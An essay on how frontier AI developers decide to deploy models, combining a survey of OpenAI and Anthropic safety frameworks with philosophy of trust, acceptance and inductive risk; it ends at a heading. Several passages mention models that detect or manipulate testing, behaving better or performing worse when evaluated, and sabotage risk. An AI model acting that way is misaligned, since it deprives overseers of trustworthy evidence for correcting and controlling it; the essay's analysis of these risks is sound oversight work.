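# Deploying frontier AI models: deciding to trust and having grounds to believe

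## What is decided when a frontier AI model is deployed?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on very large amounts of text, code and images. Once trained, they can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The company that trains a model is its developer, and it makes the first decision on the model's use. Deployment means putting the model into use, either among the developer's own staff or outside the company. Release means deployment to people outside the company.

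Deciding whether to deploy a frontier model is hard because some of the possible harms are rare but very large. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, automate serious cyberattacks, or act against its developer's wishes while doing important work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for such risks, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers cannot test for these outcomes by letting them happen. A general-purpose model also has no fixed use, so after release users keep finding new things to do with it and new ways to draw abilities out of it. For that reason, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

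Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, compared deploying AI to early civil engineering, when builders could often put up a bridge more easily than they could find out how much weight it would bear. In his account, the people in charge of an AI system must either deploy it without knowing how trustworthy it is or limit its use to what their evidence can support. Developers release frontier models, and someone in the company approves each release on incomplete evidence. That person may justifiably believe that the model is safe, may be relying on an estimate of the chance that it is not, or may have decided to treat it as trustworthy anyway.

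### From training to general release

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, which sets out a developer's rules for assessing and handling severe risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since done so. The frameworks differ, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that they tend to include timetables for testing during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of the GPT and Claude models, publish enough to show who decides and which documents they use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of OpenAI's framework was on the way, so the names of the company's committees and reports may soon change.

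The path to deployment begins with a training run. Researchers keep the unfinished model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and OpenAI forecasts the model's capabilities to decide whether to test it partway through training. Formal safety documents at this stage are a recent idea. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI aspires for these documents to be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

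The next step is to run evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on every model that the framework covers, with scores fixed in advance that signal the model may have reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's rules call for stronger safeguards. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. The scores alone do not settle the finding, which OpenAI describes as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

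If the model has crossed a threshold, the same group looks at safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or the harm of misuse or misbehaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or monitoring users. The document for this step is a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each possibility, how well it works, the risk that remains, and any weaknesses in the information. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose narrower conditions of use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice as a loop: assess the risk, add safeguards, assess again, and stop if the risk stays too high.

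Many of the most advanced models are then used inside the company before any outsider can use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this as a separate stage, with tests of the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intends) and close monitoring of its behaviour. The least visible part of the path to deployment is who approves internal use and on the basis of which documents. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about these decisions than about releases, and they cite researchers who suspect that internal rules for them may be largely absent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than any it has analysed in public. The analysis can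 therefore be published after internal use has begun.

Executives decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's main document is the risk report, issued every three to six months, in which the company states the overall risk of its models and why it proceeds. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only if its case relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk that the model adds to what other available models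 already pose. Risk reports are not timed to releases, so the document that accompanies a new model is usually its system card, where the developer reports tests and safeguards.

Outside evaluators have begun to see some of this from inside OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) whose staff evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site.

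A developer may then open the model to a limited group. The argument for safety can now rest on who the customers are, so the evidence concerns them as well as the model. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards, a claim that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. With general release, the developer can no longer make that claim and has to rely on refusals, monitoring and the limits of the model's ability.

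A developer can revisit its decision to deploy a model after general release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, staff record why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks every six months whether its report needs an update. If a developer later concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

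### Who trusts whom

To rely on someone or something is to make plans that depend on it behaving in a certain way, as a skater relies on the ice to hold. Trust, in the sense used here, is reliance that also treats the other party as answerable. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter trust her in this sense. If she goes out for the evening, they can demand an explanation and blame her, but a skater can't sensibly do that with ice. Philosophers disagree about what else trust involves. Trustworthiness is different from trust, since a sitter can deserve trust without receiving it.

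Tate complains that people speak of trust in AI as if it were one thing. A single deployment involves at least these relations:

- The developer trusts the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to its instructions when no one is checking.
- The developer trusts the safeguards to block a dangerous answer, or to catch the user, when the model fails to refuse.
- The developer trusts its tests to reveal the dangerous abilities that the model has.
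- The regulator trusts the developer to test properly, to report what it finds and to follow its own rules.
- The public trusts the developer to hold back a model that is too dangerous.
- The public trusts the regulator to notice, and to act, if the developer does not.

Strictly speaking, trust exists only between people and institutions. The developer's "trust" in a filter, a test or a model is reliance, because a filter or a test cannot owe anyone an explanation, and whether a model ever could is disputed. The engineers who built the filter and the evaluators who chose the test are answerable for them.

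The relations also depend on one another. If a test misses an ability, the developer sees no need for the safeguard that would have contained it. The regulator then reads an honest but wrong report, and the public relies on both the developer and the regulator. Test results depend partly on the model, since a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better, or perform worse, than it would in use. Anthropic declines to guarantee its safety case against sabotage partly because models may become able to detect and manipulate testing. Regulators have also used more than developers' test results. According to GovAI, developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the European Union's AI Act.

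Each party needs different evidence. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it told the public that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this was irrelevant to regulators but might well sway passengers. He calls a system "assured" only when the relevant authority has enough justified confidence in it to permit a specified use. A system can be trusted without being assured, and it can be trustworthy before anyone is able to know that it is.

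### Belief, credence, warrant and acceptance

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. A man who believes he locked his front door goes to work without thinking about it again. Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who has seen the forecast may have a credence of 0.3 that it will rain this afternoon, and neither believe nor disbelieve that it will.

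Warrant is the support from evidence that justifies a belief. Two travellers believe their train is on time, one because she has just checked the live departure board and the other because he badly wants to get home. Only she has warrant for the belief. Her belief would still have been warranted even if it turned out to be false because the train broke down a minute later.

Acceptance is a decision to use a claim as a premise in planning, whether or not one believes it. A host who has invited twenty people to dinner expects two or three to cancel but still sets twenty places and buys food for twenty. She accepts that everyone will come, though she does not believe it.

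A doctor can be right to prescribe a drug that she thinks will probably fail. Suppose a patient has a stubborn infection, and the only remaining drug clears it in three cases out of ten but causes a few days of mild nausea. The doctor should prescribe it, because a 30% chance of a cure is worth the nausea. She need not accept that the drug will work either. If she did accept it, her other plans would reflect that. For instance, she might cancel the follow-up visit and send the patient off on holiday. If she books a blood test for Friday, she is acting on the odds. Her prescription alone does not show what she believes, and the same is true of a developer's decision to release a model.

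### Three readings of a sign-off

Suppose an executive reads the capability results, the description of the safeguards and the assessment of the remaining risk, then signs the approval to deploy. She could mean "we believe it is safe", "we put the chance of disaster at *p* and proceed", or "we will proceed as if it were safe". Suppose also that three weeks after release an outside researcher finds a wording that gets past the model's refusals one time in fifty, but nobody has been harmed so far.

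"We believe it is safe" is a claim that the model is safe enough for the stated use. If the model isn't, the claim is false, whatever anyone thought when signing, and a disaster in ordinary use would be strong evidence that it was false. A critic can also challenge the evidence for the claim without addressing whether it is true, for example by showing that the testers never tried wordings of this kind. The people who vouched for the claim answer for the error and are excused only if their evidence was good. The researcher's discovery bears on the belief immediately. If the evidence no longer supports the belief, the sign-off is no longer justified, and the company should restrict the model or repair the safeguards. OpenAI's documents often use the language of belief. Its advisory group recommends deployment when it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient. In *Path to Astra*, from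 September 2026, OpenAI recalled its earlier view that its Astra model might reach the critical level of cyber ability, then wrote, after more tests, "We now believe" that it does.

An estimate of *p* is harder to refute. If the developer puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and a rival analyst puts it at 1 in 100, a disaster would not prove the developer wrong, since 1 in 1,000 events do happen. But a disaster is ten times as likely under the rival's estimate, so it would multiply the odds for that estimate over the developer's by ten. A release without disaster would barely help to choose between the estimates, because its probability is 0.999 under the developer's and 0.99 under the rival's. Critics will mostly have to challenge how the developer reached the number.

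Responsibility is again split between the analysts, who answer for *p*, and the executives, who answer for deciding that other people should bear a risk of that size. New evidence changes the decision only if it moves *p* across the company's limit. If the limit is 1 in 500, the release stands if the researcher's discovery raises *p* to 1 in 700, but not if it raises *p* to 1 in 300. Some current practice fits this reading. OpenAI reports that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for several kinds of risk, including cyberattack and loss of control over a model.

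"We will proceed as if it were safe" states a policy and makes no claim about the model, so no fact about the model can make it false. Critics can still call the policy reckless, or show that the person who signed it had no authority to adopt it or broke its conditions. Whoever adopted it is responsible for the outcome, and cannot simply plead that the evidence was misleading, because they never said that the evidence settled the matter. When the policy treats the model as more trustworthy than the evidence alone would justify, it is trust by policy. The researcher's discovery does not automatically change anything, because a premise adopted by decision stays in force until someone withdraws it or a condition written into the policy is met. It therefore matters a good deal whether anyone wrote such conditions down.

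Developers already use acceptance as a precaution when they plan as if a model were dangerous without needing to believe that it is. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

Other decisions are harder to classify. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. In the same notice it wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The wording of the notice is consistent with reading the determination either as a belief with less warrant than the company wanted or as a premise it adopted for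 planning and hedged with a second document.

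## Can someone decide to trust without believing?

People cannot choose a belief the way they choose to sign a document. A man offered £1,000 to believe on a Thursday that it is Tuesday can say the words, but he cannot make himself believe them. An executive who approves a release on the basis that "we will proceed as if it were safe" has made a choice, but philosophers disagree about whether that choice could be trust. If trust requires belief, a company cannot trust a model by policy and can only act as though it did. If trust can begin with a decision, the company may have reasons for trusting that have nothing to do with evidence, and those reasons need to be assessed. The philosophers in this debate wrote mostly about friends, servants and teenagers, so applying their conclusions to companies and AI models requires care.

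### Falling backwards

Richard Holton, in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), drew on an exercise from drama classes. One student stands in the middle of a circle with her eyes shut while the others spin her round until she loses her bearings. She then lets herself fall backwards, knees straight and arms by her sides, for the others to catch her. Just before falling, she considers whether to do it, and this feels to her like deciding whether to trust them.

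Holton took that feeling at face value. The student may be very unsure that the others will catch her, and she cannot simply decide to be sure, because wanting the class to succeed is not evidence of what they will do. But she can still decide to fall, and if that is a decision to trust, then trusting them does not require believing that they will catch her.

Holton agreed that trust takes more than reliance. A trickster can rely on his victim, and if the victim does something unexpected, the trickster is disappointed but has not been betrayed. Holton defines trust as reliance from the "participant stance", the attitude people take towards those they hold responsible and can therefore resent or thank. The student takes this stance towards her classmates and would feel betrayed if they stepped aside for a joke, so she does more than rely on them. Her trust has the feature that separates the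 parents' trust in a babysitter from the skater's reliance on the ice, even though she is not confident.

Holton also described a shopkeeper who discovers that her new employee was recently convicted of petty theft. She can decide to leave him in charge of the till, perhaps because she thinks trust is the best way to draw him back into the moral community. But Holton held that while one can trust someone without believing that he will come through, one can't trust him while believing that he will fail. If the shopkeeper is certain that the money will disappear, she may have some reason to leave it in the till, but she isn't trusting him with it.

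Holton made a bolder claim about trusting what people say. He thought that if a friend is accused of something and says she didn't do it, one could decide to trust her to speak sincerely and with knowledge, and come to believe she is innocent as a result.

### Reasons to trust and reasons to believe

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, agreed that trust exposes a person to betrayal, but she thought Holton had failed to distinguish two things that can happen just before the student falls. In one case, the student asks herself whether she trusts these people and concludes that they will catch her. If she still feels afraid, she can dismiss her fear as irrational, like a fear of the dark. In the other case, she reaches no conclusion. She falls because it will be good for the group, or because refusing would hurt their feelings, and her fear is reasonable because it matches her own assessment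 of the risk. Hieronymi calls the first case full-fledged trust and the second entrusting, which means giving someone charge of something valuable despite one's doubts.

Hieronymi argues that a reason supports a belief by bearing on whether the belief is true. The student's conviction that trusting would be good for the class doesn't bear on whether the others will catch her. It can lead her to want to trust them, or to fall, but it cannot be her reason for believing that they will catch her. Hieronymi adds that the more someone needs reasons of this kind to make up for missing confidence, the less they trust.

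Hieronymi supports the claim with ordinary cases. In one, two people agree to meet for dinner. One of them then learns that all the other's friends will be out celebrating a promotion that evening. He doubts that she will come but goes to the restaurant anyway. She does come, and when he tells her about his doubts, she is more bothered by them than impressed that he came. In another case, a man tells a friend a secret and she reveals it. Hieronymi thinks the betrayal is greater if he had full confidence in her than if he had doubts and told her because friends ought to trust one another. If he had doubts, he knew he was taking a risk and can console himself with that.

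The accused friend is her strongest case against Holton. The friend wants people to believe her. Someone who merely plans as if she were innocent gives her the benefit of the doubt, which is less than she asked for. He also can't come to believe her by Holton's route, because he would know that his belief came from a decision that had nothing to do with whether she did it, and a rational person who knows that about a belief gives it up.

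Other philosophers do not share all of her intuitions. Frost-Arnold (2012), in *The cognitive attitude of rational trust*, finds it just as natural for the dinner guest to apologise for giving cause for doubt and to thank her companion for trusting her anyway. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, observes that a betrayal does not become worse merely because the victim was irrationally certain that it would not happen. These are fair points against treating trust amid doubt as second-rate, but they do not affect the argument about reasons, which is the part that applies to deployment. A launch date, a customer's need or the hope of new medicines may give a company a good reason to release a model, but none of them gives it any more reason to believe that the model is safe.

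Hieronymi also denies that confidence is enough for trust. Someone who believes a friend's story because her statements have a good statistical record is treating her like a reliable thermometer. On the account Hieronymi tentatively prefers, a trusting belief rests on the other person's competence, goodwill and reasons for acting, above all the reason that someone is counting on her. By that standard, a developer who concludes from thousands of test runs that a model will refuse dangerous requests may have a well-supported belief, but does not trust the model.

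### Trust as a belief about interests

Social scientists have often preferred a simpler account, on which trust is a kind of prediction. In the best-known version, Russell Hardin argued that one person trusts another when she expects his interests to "encapsulate" her own, so that he has a motive to take hers into account. Faulkner (2014), in *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, quotes Hardin's explanation that this usually happens because the other person wants the relationship to continue, whether for money, affection or reputation. A driver may trust her mechanic in this sense because he wants her business next year. If she hears that he is about to close the garage, she has less reason to expect an honest bill.

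On this view, nobody can simply decide to trust. The driver looks at the mechanic's incentives and forms a belief about what the mechanic will do.

Critics object that Hardin has described reliance rather than trust. Dormandy (2020), in her *Introduction* to a collection on trust and knowledge, gives the example of a house sale in which each side counts on the other's self-interest. If the buyer pulls out at the last minute, the seller may be annoyed but has no cause to feel betrayed. Faulkner imagines a man waiting for a friend at an agreed place. She turns up, but only because it is on her way home. He predicted correctly but still resents her, because he thinks his waiting there should have been her reason for coming. Faulkner therefore separates predictive trust, a belief about what someone will do, from affective trust, an expectation that the other person will be moved by one's dependence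 on them.

Hardin's account may still be the most useful one for a regulator, even if it leaves out part of what people mean by trust. A regulator can investigate whether a developer would lose more by hiding a bad test result than by reporting it. It is much harder to find out whether the developer is moved by the thought that the public depends on it.

### Trusting people to make them trustworthy

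The shopkeeper hopes that her trust will change the employee. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust and trace the idea to Horsburgh's *The Ethics of Trust* (1960). In the standard example from later work, a father leaves his teenage daughter in charge of the house for the weekend because he wants her to become responsible, though he has little confidence that she will look after it. In Dormandy's more extreme version, the father thinks his daughter will probably wreck the house, and leaves her there because he expects her to learn from feeling sorry afterwards. Holton's limit would rule this out as trust, and philosophers disagree about whether it is trust or a convincing imitation.

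In *On Being Trusted*, Hertzberg considers why being trusted should make someone more trustworthy, from the side of the person who is trusted. He recalls a scene from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados*, in which Pedro, a boy from a violent street gang, enters a rehabilitation school. The principal gives him fifty pesos and sends him on an errand. Pedro might well have pocketed the money if the principal had dropped it by accident, but once the principal has trusted him with it, he wants to deliver it. When a member of his old gang robs him outside the gates, he is too ashamed to go back.

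Hertzberg thinks the trust had this hold on Pedro because the principal had so little evidence that Pedro was trustworthy. Pedro could see that the principal was treating him as someone able to choose whether to honour the trust. If he had thought the principal was calculating the odds, he might have tried to outsmart him. Hertzberg holds that, in general, the weaker the outside grounds for someone's trust, the more it obliges the person who receives it.

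This makes therapeutic trust fragile, since it works best when the trusted person doesn't notice its purpose. Montaigne gave a servant unsupervised charge of his purse, and thought that such reckless trust obliged the man to be honest. Faulkner argues that the obligation would vanish if the servant saw the arrangement as merely a technique for making him behave, rather than as a sign that Montaigne really presumed he was honest. Checks can spoil the effect for the same reason. If the shopkeeper hides a camera above the till and the employee finds it, he learns that she suspects him, and her show of trust may then do more harm than an open rule that two people count the money.

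### Using a claim as a premise

When Holton's student falls, she does something more definite than hoping but less than believing. The idea of acceptance helps describe this. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen treated belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of reasoning from it whatever one feels. A defence lawyer can accept her client's innocence during the trial and reason from it, while privately thinking that he did it.

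Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), listed four ways in which acceptance differs from reasonable belief:

| | Reasonable belief | Acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | stays the same from one setting to another | can hold for one decision and lapse for the next |
| What shapes it | mainly evidence | practical reasons as well as evidence |
| Control | not directly voluntary | voluntary |
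| Consistency | has to fit with a person's other beliefs | has to fit only with the other premises in use in that context |

According to Bratman, people reason from their beliefs by default, but for a particular decision they can add a claim they do not believe or set aside one they do. Frost-Arnold (2008), in *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, reports his example of a man who owns a chair and a tall ladder. He thinks both are highly and equally likely to be sound, and would accept the same odds in a bet on either. Yet he sits on the chair without a thought and does not take the ladder's soundness for granted when he is about to climb it, because a mistake about the ladder would hurt him far more. Similarly, a driver on New Year's Eve may plan as if everyone else on the road were drunk, because doing so takes little effort and could save her life.

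Both examples lead to caution, as does OpenAI's practice of treating a model as past a capability threshold when the company cannot rule it out. But in another of Bratman's examples, a soldier who doubts that she will survive tomorrow's battle plans the day after on the optimistic assumption that she will, because otherwise she could not plan it at all. A developer that accepts its model's safety is closer to the soldier than to the man with the ladder. But if the soldier is wrong, only her plans are wasted. The developer needs some other reason for not letting the consequences of a mistake decide the matter, which raises the question of how much evidence to demand before accepting a claim when an error would be serious.

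### Trust as acceptance

Frost-Arnold uses Bratman's distinction to explain both kinds of case with one account. On her account, A trusts B to do something if and only if A either believes or accepts that B will do it, and so can use that claim as a premise in planning. The confident student believes that her classmates will catch her, and the doubtful one accepts it. Frost-Arnold says she is using "trust" loosely, to cover reliance as well, so her account explains how trust works in planning but doesn't address betrayal.

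The account allows for several reasons to trust without evidence. Besides therapeutic trust, it includes "coping" trust, in which a person trusts to simplify her life. A patient facing a minor procedure hardly knows her doctor and has read that supervision of doctors in the area is lax. Investigating him would take time and make her anxious, so she decides to plan on his being competent. "Corrective" trust makes up for prejudice. In the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, a father looking for his missing son dismisses the suspicions of the son's girlfriend as female intuition. If he noticed his bias, he might not know how much credibility she deserved, but he could choose to treat her as a competent witness and search accordingly.

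Evidence still limits what a person can reasonably accept. Anyone can suppose that they have a million dollars and work out how they would invest it. Accepting the claim would mean acting on it, for example by phoning a broker, which is unreasonable for someone with an empty bank account. Frost-Arnold argues that overwhelming evidence against a claim makes it unreasonable to accept in almost any context, which is why nobody can decide to trust a known con artist with their retirement savings. A policy of trusting a model would be unreasonable for the same reason if tests had repeatedly shown the model doing what the policy assumes it will not do.

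She also separates acceptance from pretence, and criticises Holton for describing trust as a kind of acting-as-if. A person who tells a friend a secret in order to catch her passing it on acts as if he trusted her, but his plan depends on her telling others. A company's claim of trust can likewise be checked against its conduct. If a developer says that it trusts a model to work unsupervised, but keeps it away from the company's own important systems, then its plans are not based on that trust.

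Carter objects that people can trust without accepting. Suppose a parent lends a teenager the car for the weekend, hoping to build trust, and buys extra insurance. The parent is not planning on the premise that the car will come back safely, because the insurance is for the case where it doesn't. Yet the parent still seems to trust the teenager. Frost-Arnold had considered a similar case, in which a teacher expects a guest speaker but prepares a film in case the speaker forgets to come. Frost-Arnold says that merely imagining what to do would be compatible with trust, but that active preparation shows some distrust, and enough of it means that the teacher does not trust the speaker. Carter replies that insurance only limits the damage if the teenager fails, whereas sending people along in the car is meant to make failure less likely.

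Developers take both kinds of precaution. A plan for withdrawing a model after an incident works like insurance, while a filter that blocks dangerous answers is more like an adult in the passenger seat. On either philosopher's view, a developer that surrounds a model with filters and monitors is relying on more than the model. It is probably accepting that the model and its safeguards together are safe enough, which requires different evidence from the claim that the model is safe on its own. A critic of a release therefore first needs to know which claim the company accepted.

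Carter's second objection is harder to answer. Suppose the parent doesn't want to build trust and just wants the car back. Trusting a teenager with a patchy record is then foolish, although it might have been sensible if the parent had wanted to help the teenager grow up. The parent may accept exactly the same claim in both cases. Frost-Arnold rules out acceptance against overwhelming evidence, but that does not separate good trust from bad in the many cases where the evidence is merely thin.

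She could reply that the practical reasons do this. She says, for instance, that coping trust can be rational when betrayal would do little harm. If so, her defence of trust without belief is little help to a developer with a dangerous model. The patient saves herself hours of worry over a minor procedure, while a developer that skipped an investigation would save a few weeks of work at the risk of many deaths. Acceptance makes it possible to trust a model by policy, but it gives no reason to do so. Whether any reason is good enough when other people bear the risk is an ethical question.

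### Whether a company can believe

The discussion so far has been about individuals, who have beliefs of their own. Companies and government agencies decide through committees, and it is less clear that they have beliefs.

In one of Bratman's examples, three people are considering whether to build a house together. They agree to plan on the highest estimate from each subcontractor, because a shared figure makes the discussion easier. None of them may believe the house will cost that much, and they would use another figure if asked to bet on the price. But as a group they accept the high estimate and base their plan on it.

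Some philosophers think groups can have beliefs too. Margaret Gilbert argued in *On Social Facts* (1989) that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body, even if few of them privately believe it. K. Brad Wray replied in *Collective Belief and Acceptance* (2001) that this is acceptance rather than belief, because groups adopt such views in light of their goals, and beliefs are not formed that way.

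Companies show signs of both acceptance and belief. OpenAI can adopt a position by a decision of its leadership and hold it for a single purpose, such as choosing safeguards, which looks like acceptance. But its stated views can also change in response to evidence, even when the conclusion is unwelcome. OpenAI revised its view of Astra's cyber ability after more tests, and the new view meant that stronger safeguards were needed. A person who changed her mind in that way would be showing the main sign of belief.

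If Wray is right, no company can fully trust anything in Hieronymi's sense, because full trust requires belief. The same would hold for an agency that bases its decision on a developer's report. The official who reads the report may believe it, but the agency can only adopt it as a premise. The damage is limited, because the individuals who assess a model do have beliefs, and one can ask how well the evidence supports them. "We believe it is safe" becomes misleading when a company's leaders have adopted the statement for a launch and the analysts who ran the tests doubt it. A company can guard against this by recording each assessor's view, including any dissent, alongside the position it adopts.

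### Trusting a model or only relying on it

Hertzberg would say that nobody can trust an AI model. He holds that only a human being can betray trust, and that there is no trust where nothing would count as a betrayal. People can rely on a tool or measuring instrument, and sometimes rely on one another in much the same way. Mark Ryan argued similarly in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that what people call trust in AI is a form of reliance, because AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what it does.

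The easiest way to resist this is to use the word "trust" more broadly. Dormandy allows that people can trust shelves and software, before turning to trust in persons, and Faulkner quotes the philosopher Martin Hollis, who trusted his apple tree to bear apples and not oranges. People can obviously trust a model in this predictive sense, but then the disagreement is only about words. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argued more ambitiously in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI systems have obligations that come from their functions, and that a system is trustworthy if it meets them. But a kettle also has a function, and nobody sensibly resents a kettle that fails to boil. Simion and Kelp may have explained what makes an AI system good of its kind without showing that anyone could hold it to account.

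Current models blur the contrast with instruments. Unlike a thermometer, a model can explain a step it took, acknowledge a mistake and change course when a user objects. Developers have also begun to assess models in terms usually reserved for agents, as in Anthropic's sabotage report and OpenAI's alignment tests. But developers study a model's aims to predict what it will do, as a trickster studies his victim's, and all the stricter accounts of trust count this as reliance rather than trust. To go further, someone would have to show that the model's explanations reflect what produced its behaviour, and that blaming the model could be more than a way of adjusting it. For now, it is safer to say that developers rely on models and that other people trust developers.

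Therapeutic trust would demand still more of a model, because such trust is supposed to change whoever receives it. Pedro noticed that the principal was depending on him, understood this as trust and took it as a reason to be honest. A developer can tell a model in its instructions that people are depending on it. Since models learn from human writing, in which people often live up to the trust others place in them, this might make the model more likely to do the same, even if it has no sense of obligation.

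A lasting change is less likely. The teenage daughter remembers her weekend in charge, and it may affect how she behaves next time. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so an act of trust in one conversation has no effect on the next unless the system stores notes or the developer trains the model on the record. If the developer does, the training changes the model, and much the same training could have been done in a sandbox without entrusting the model with anything.

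Montaigne's servant must not see the trust as a technique. The same problem also arises with AI models, because developers publish descriptions of their tests and monitoring, and later models may learn from those descriptions. A model that can recognise a test may treat a declaration of trust as part of one.

A developer could at least test whether a model does better when told that people are depending on it. It could give the model the same tasks with and without that statement, remove every visible sign of monitoring from half the trials, and check whether any improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks. If the improvement carried over, the developer would have a reason to include the statement, as well as ordinary evidence about how the model behaves, which can support a belief. It could gather much of that evidence before release, whereas Holton's shopkeeper could learn how her employee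 responded to trust only by leaving him with the till, risking her own money.

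## Should the decision accept that a model is safe or weigh the probability that it is not?

Bratman's man with the ladder demands more assurance when a mistake would hurt him more. In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about whether researchers should reason this way when they decide which hypotheses to accept. The problem is now called inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim that the evidence does not settle. A team that tests a frontier model faces the same problem when it reports to the executive who will decide whether to release the model. The team can report that the model is safe, or report the probability that it is not and leave the executive to decide what to do.

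### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires more confidence than accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. Since the seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

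On Rudner's view, a test team that reports "this model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" has already decided how much risk of error is tolerable. The team may not have noticed this if it chose its standard out of habit. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5%. A team that uses one of them is relying on someone else's judgement of how serious an error would be, probably from a field where errors do much less harm. So the executive should ask what standard the team used, and the team needs to know what the executive plans to do with the finding.

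In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) drew a different conclusion from similar examples. Suppose that tests on a batch of polio vaccine make it very probable that the batch contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a doctor to inoculate children. If the tester accepts or rejects the batch, the decision will be wrong for one of them. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each user weigh it against the stakes.

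The same finding about a model can also inform several decisions. A result on its knowledge of biology, for example, might bear on whether to give the model to forty vetted laboratories, sell access to the public, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the model), which anyone could then copy and alter. A team that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" has to guess which of these the executive is considering. If it reports a probability, she can weigh each option.

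Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so the value judgement remains. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. His answer works for a credence that someone holds, since a person can be 30% confident of rain without accepting any claim about her own confidence. It works less well for a reported probability. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), discussed studies of the chemical dioxin in which pathologists had to decide whether borderline changes in rats' livers counted as tumours. People who test models similarly have to decide whether half-correct instructions for a dangerous procedure count as a success. Testers who worry more about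 missing a dangerous model than about delaying a safe one will count more of these answers as successes. The executive then receives a number that already reflects some of the team's caution, and she may add her own. The team can reduce this problem by also reporting the number it would get if it counted the borderline answers the other way.

Isaac Levi disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey. In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), he argued that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting a hypothesis as true is different from acting on it for a particular purpose. Inquirers have to balance the risk of error against the value of having an answer, but they can do this by the standards of inquiry, without considering what would happen to patients. On this view, a test team can conclude that a model lacks some ability, and an executive can agree but still refuse to act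 on that conclusion when lives are at risk.

Levi's position has the advantage of keeping the launch date out of the team's reasoning. It fits Hieronymi's point that a practical benefit gives nobody more reason to believe that a model is safe. But a conclusion that is good enough for a scientific journal may be far from adequate for a public release. The executive still needs to know the probability that the conclusion is wrong, so she needs something like Jeffrey's number.

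### Weighing the odds

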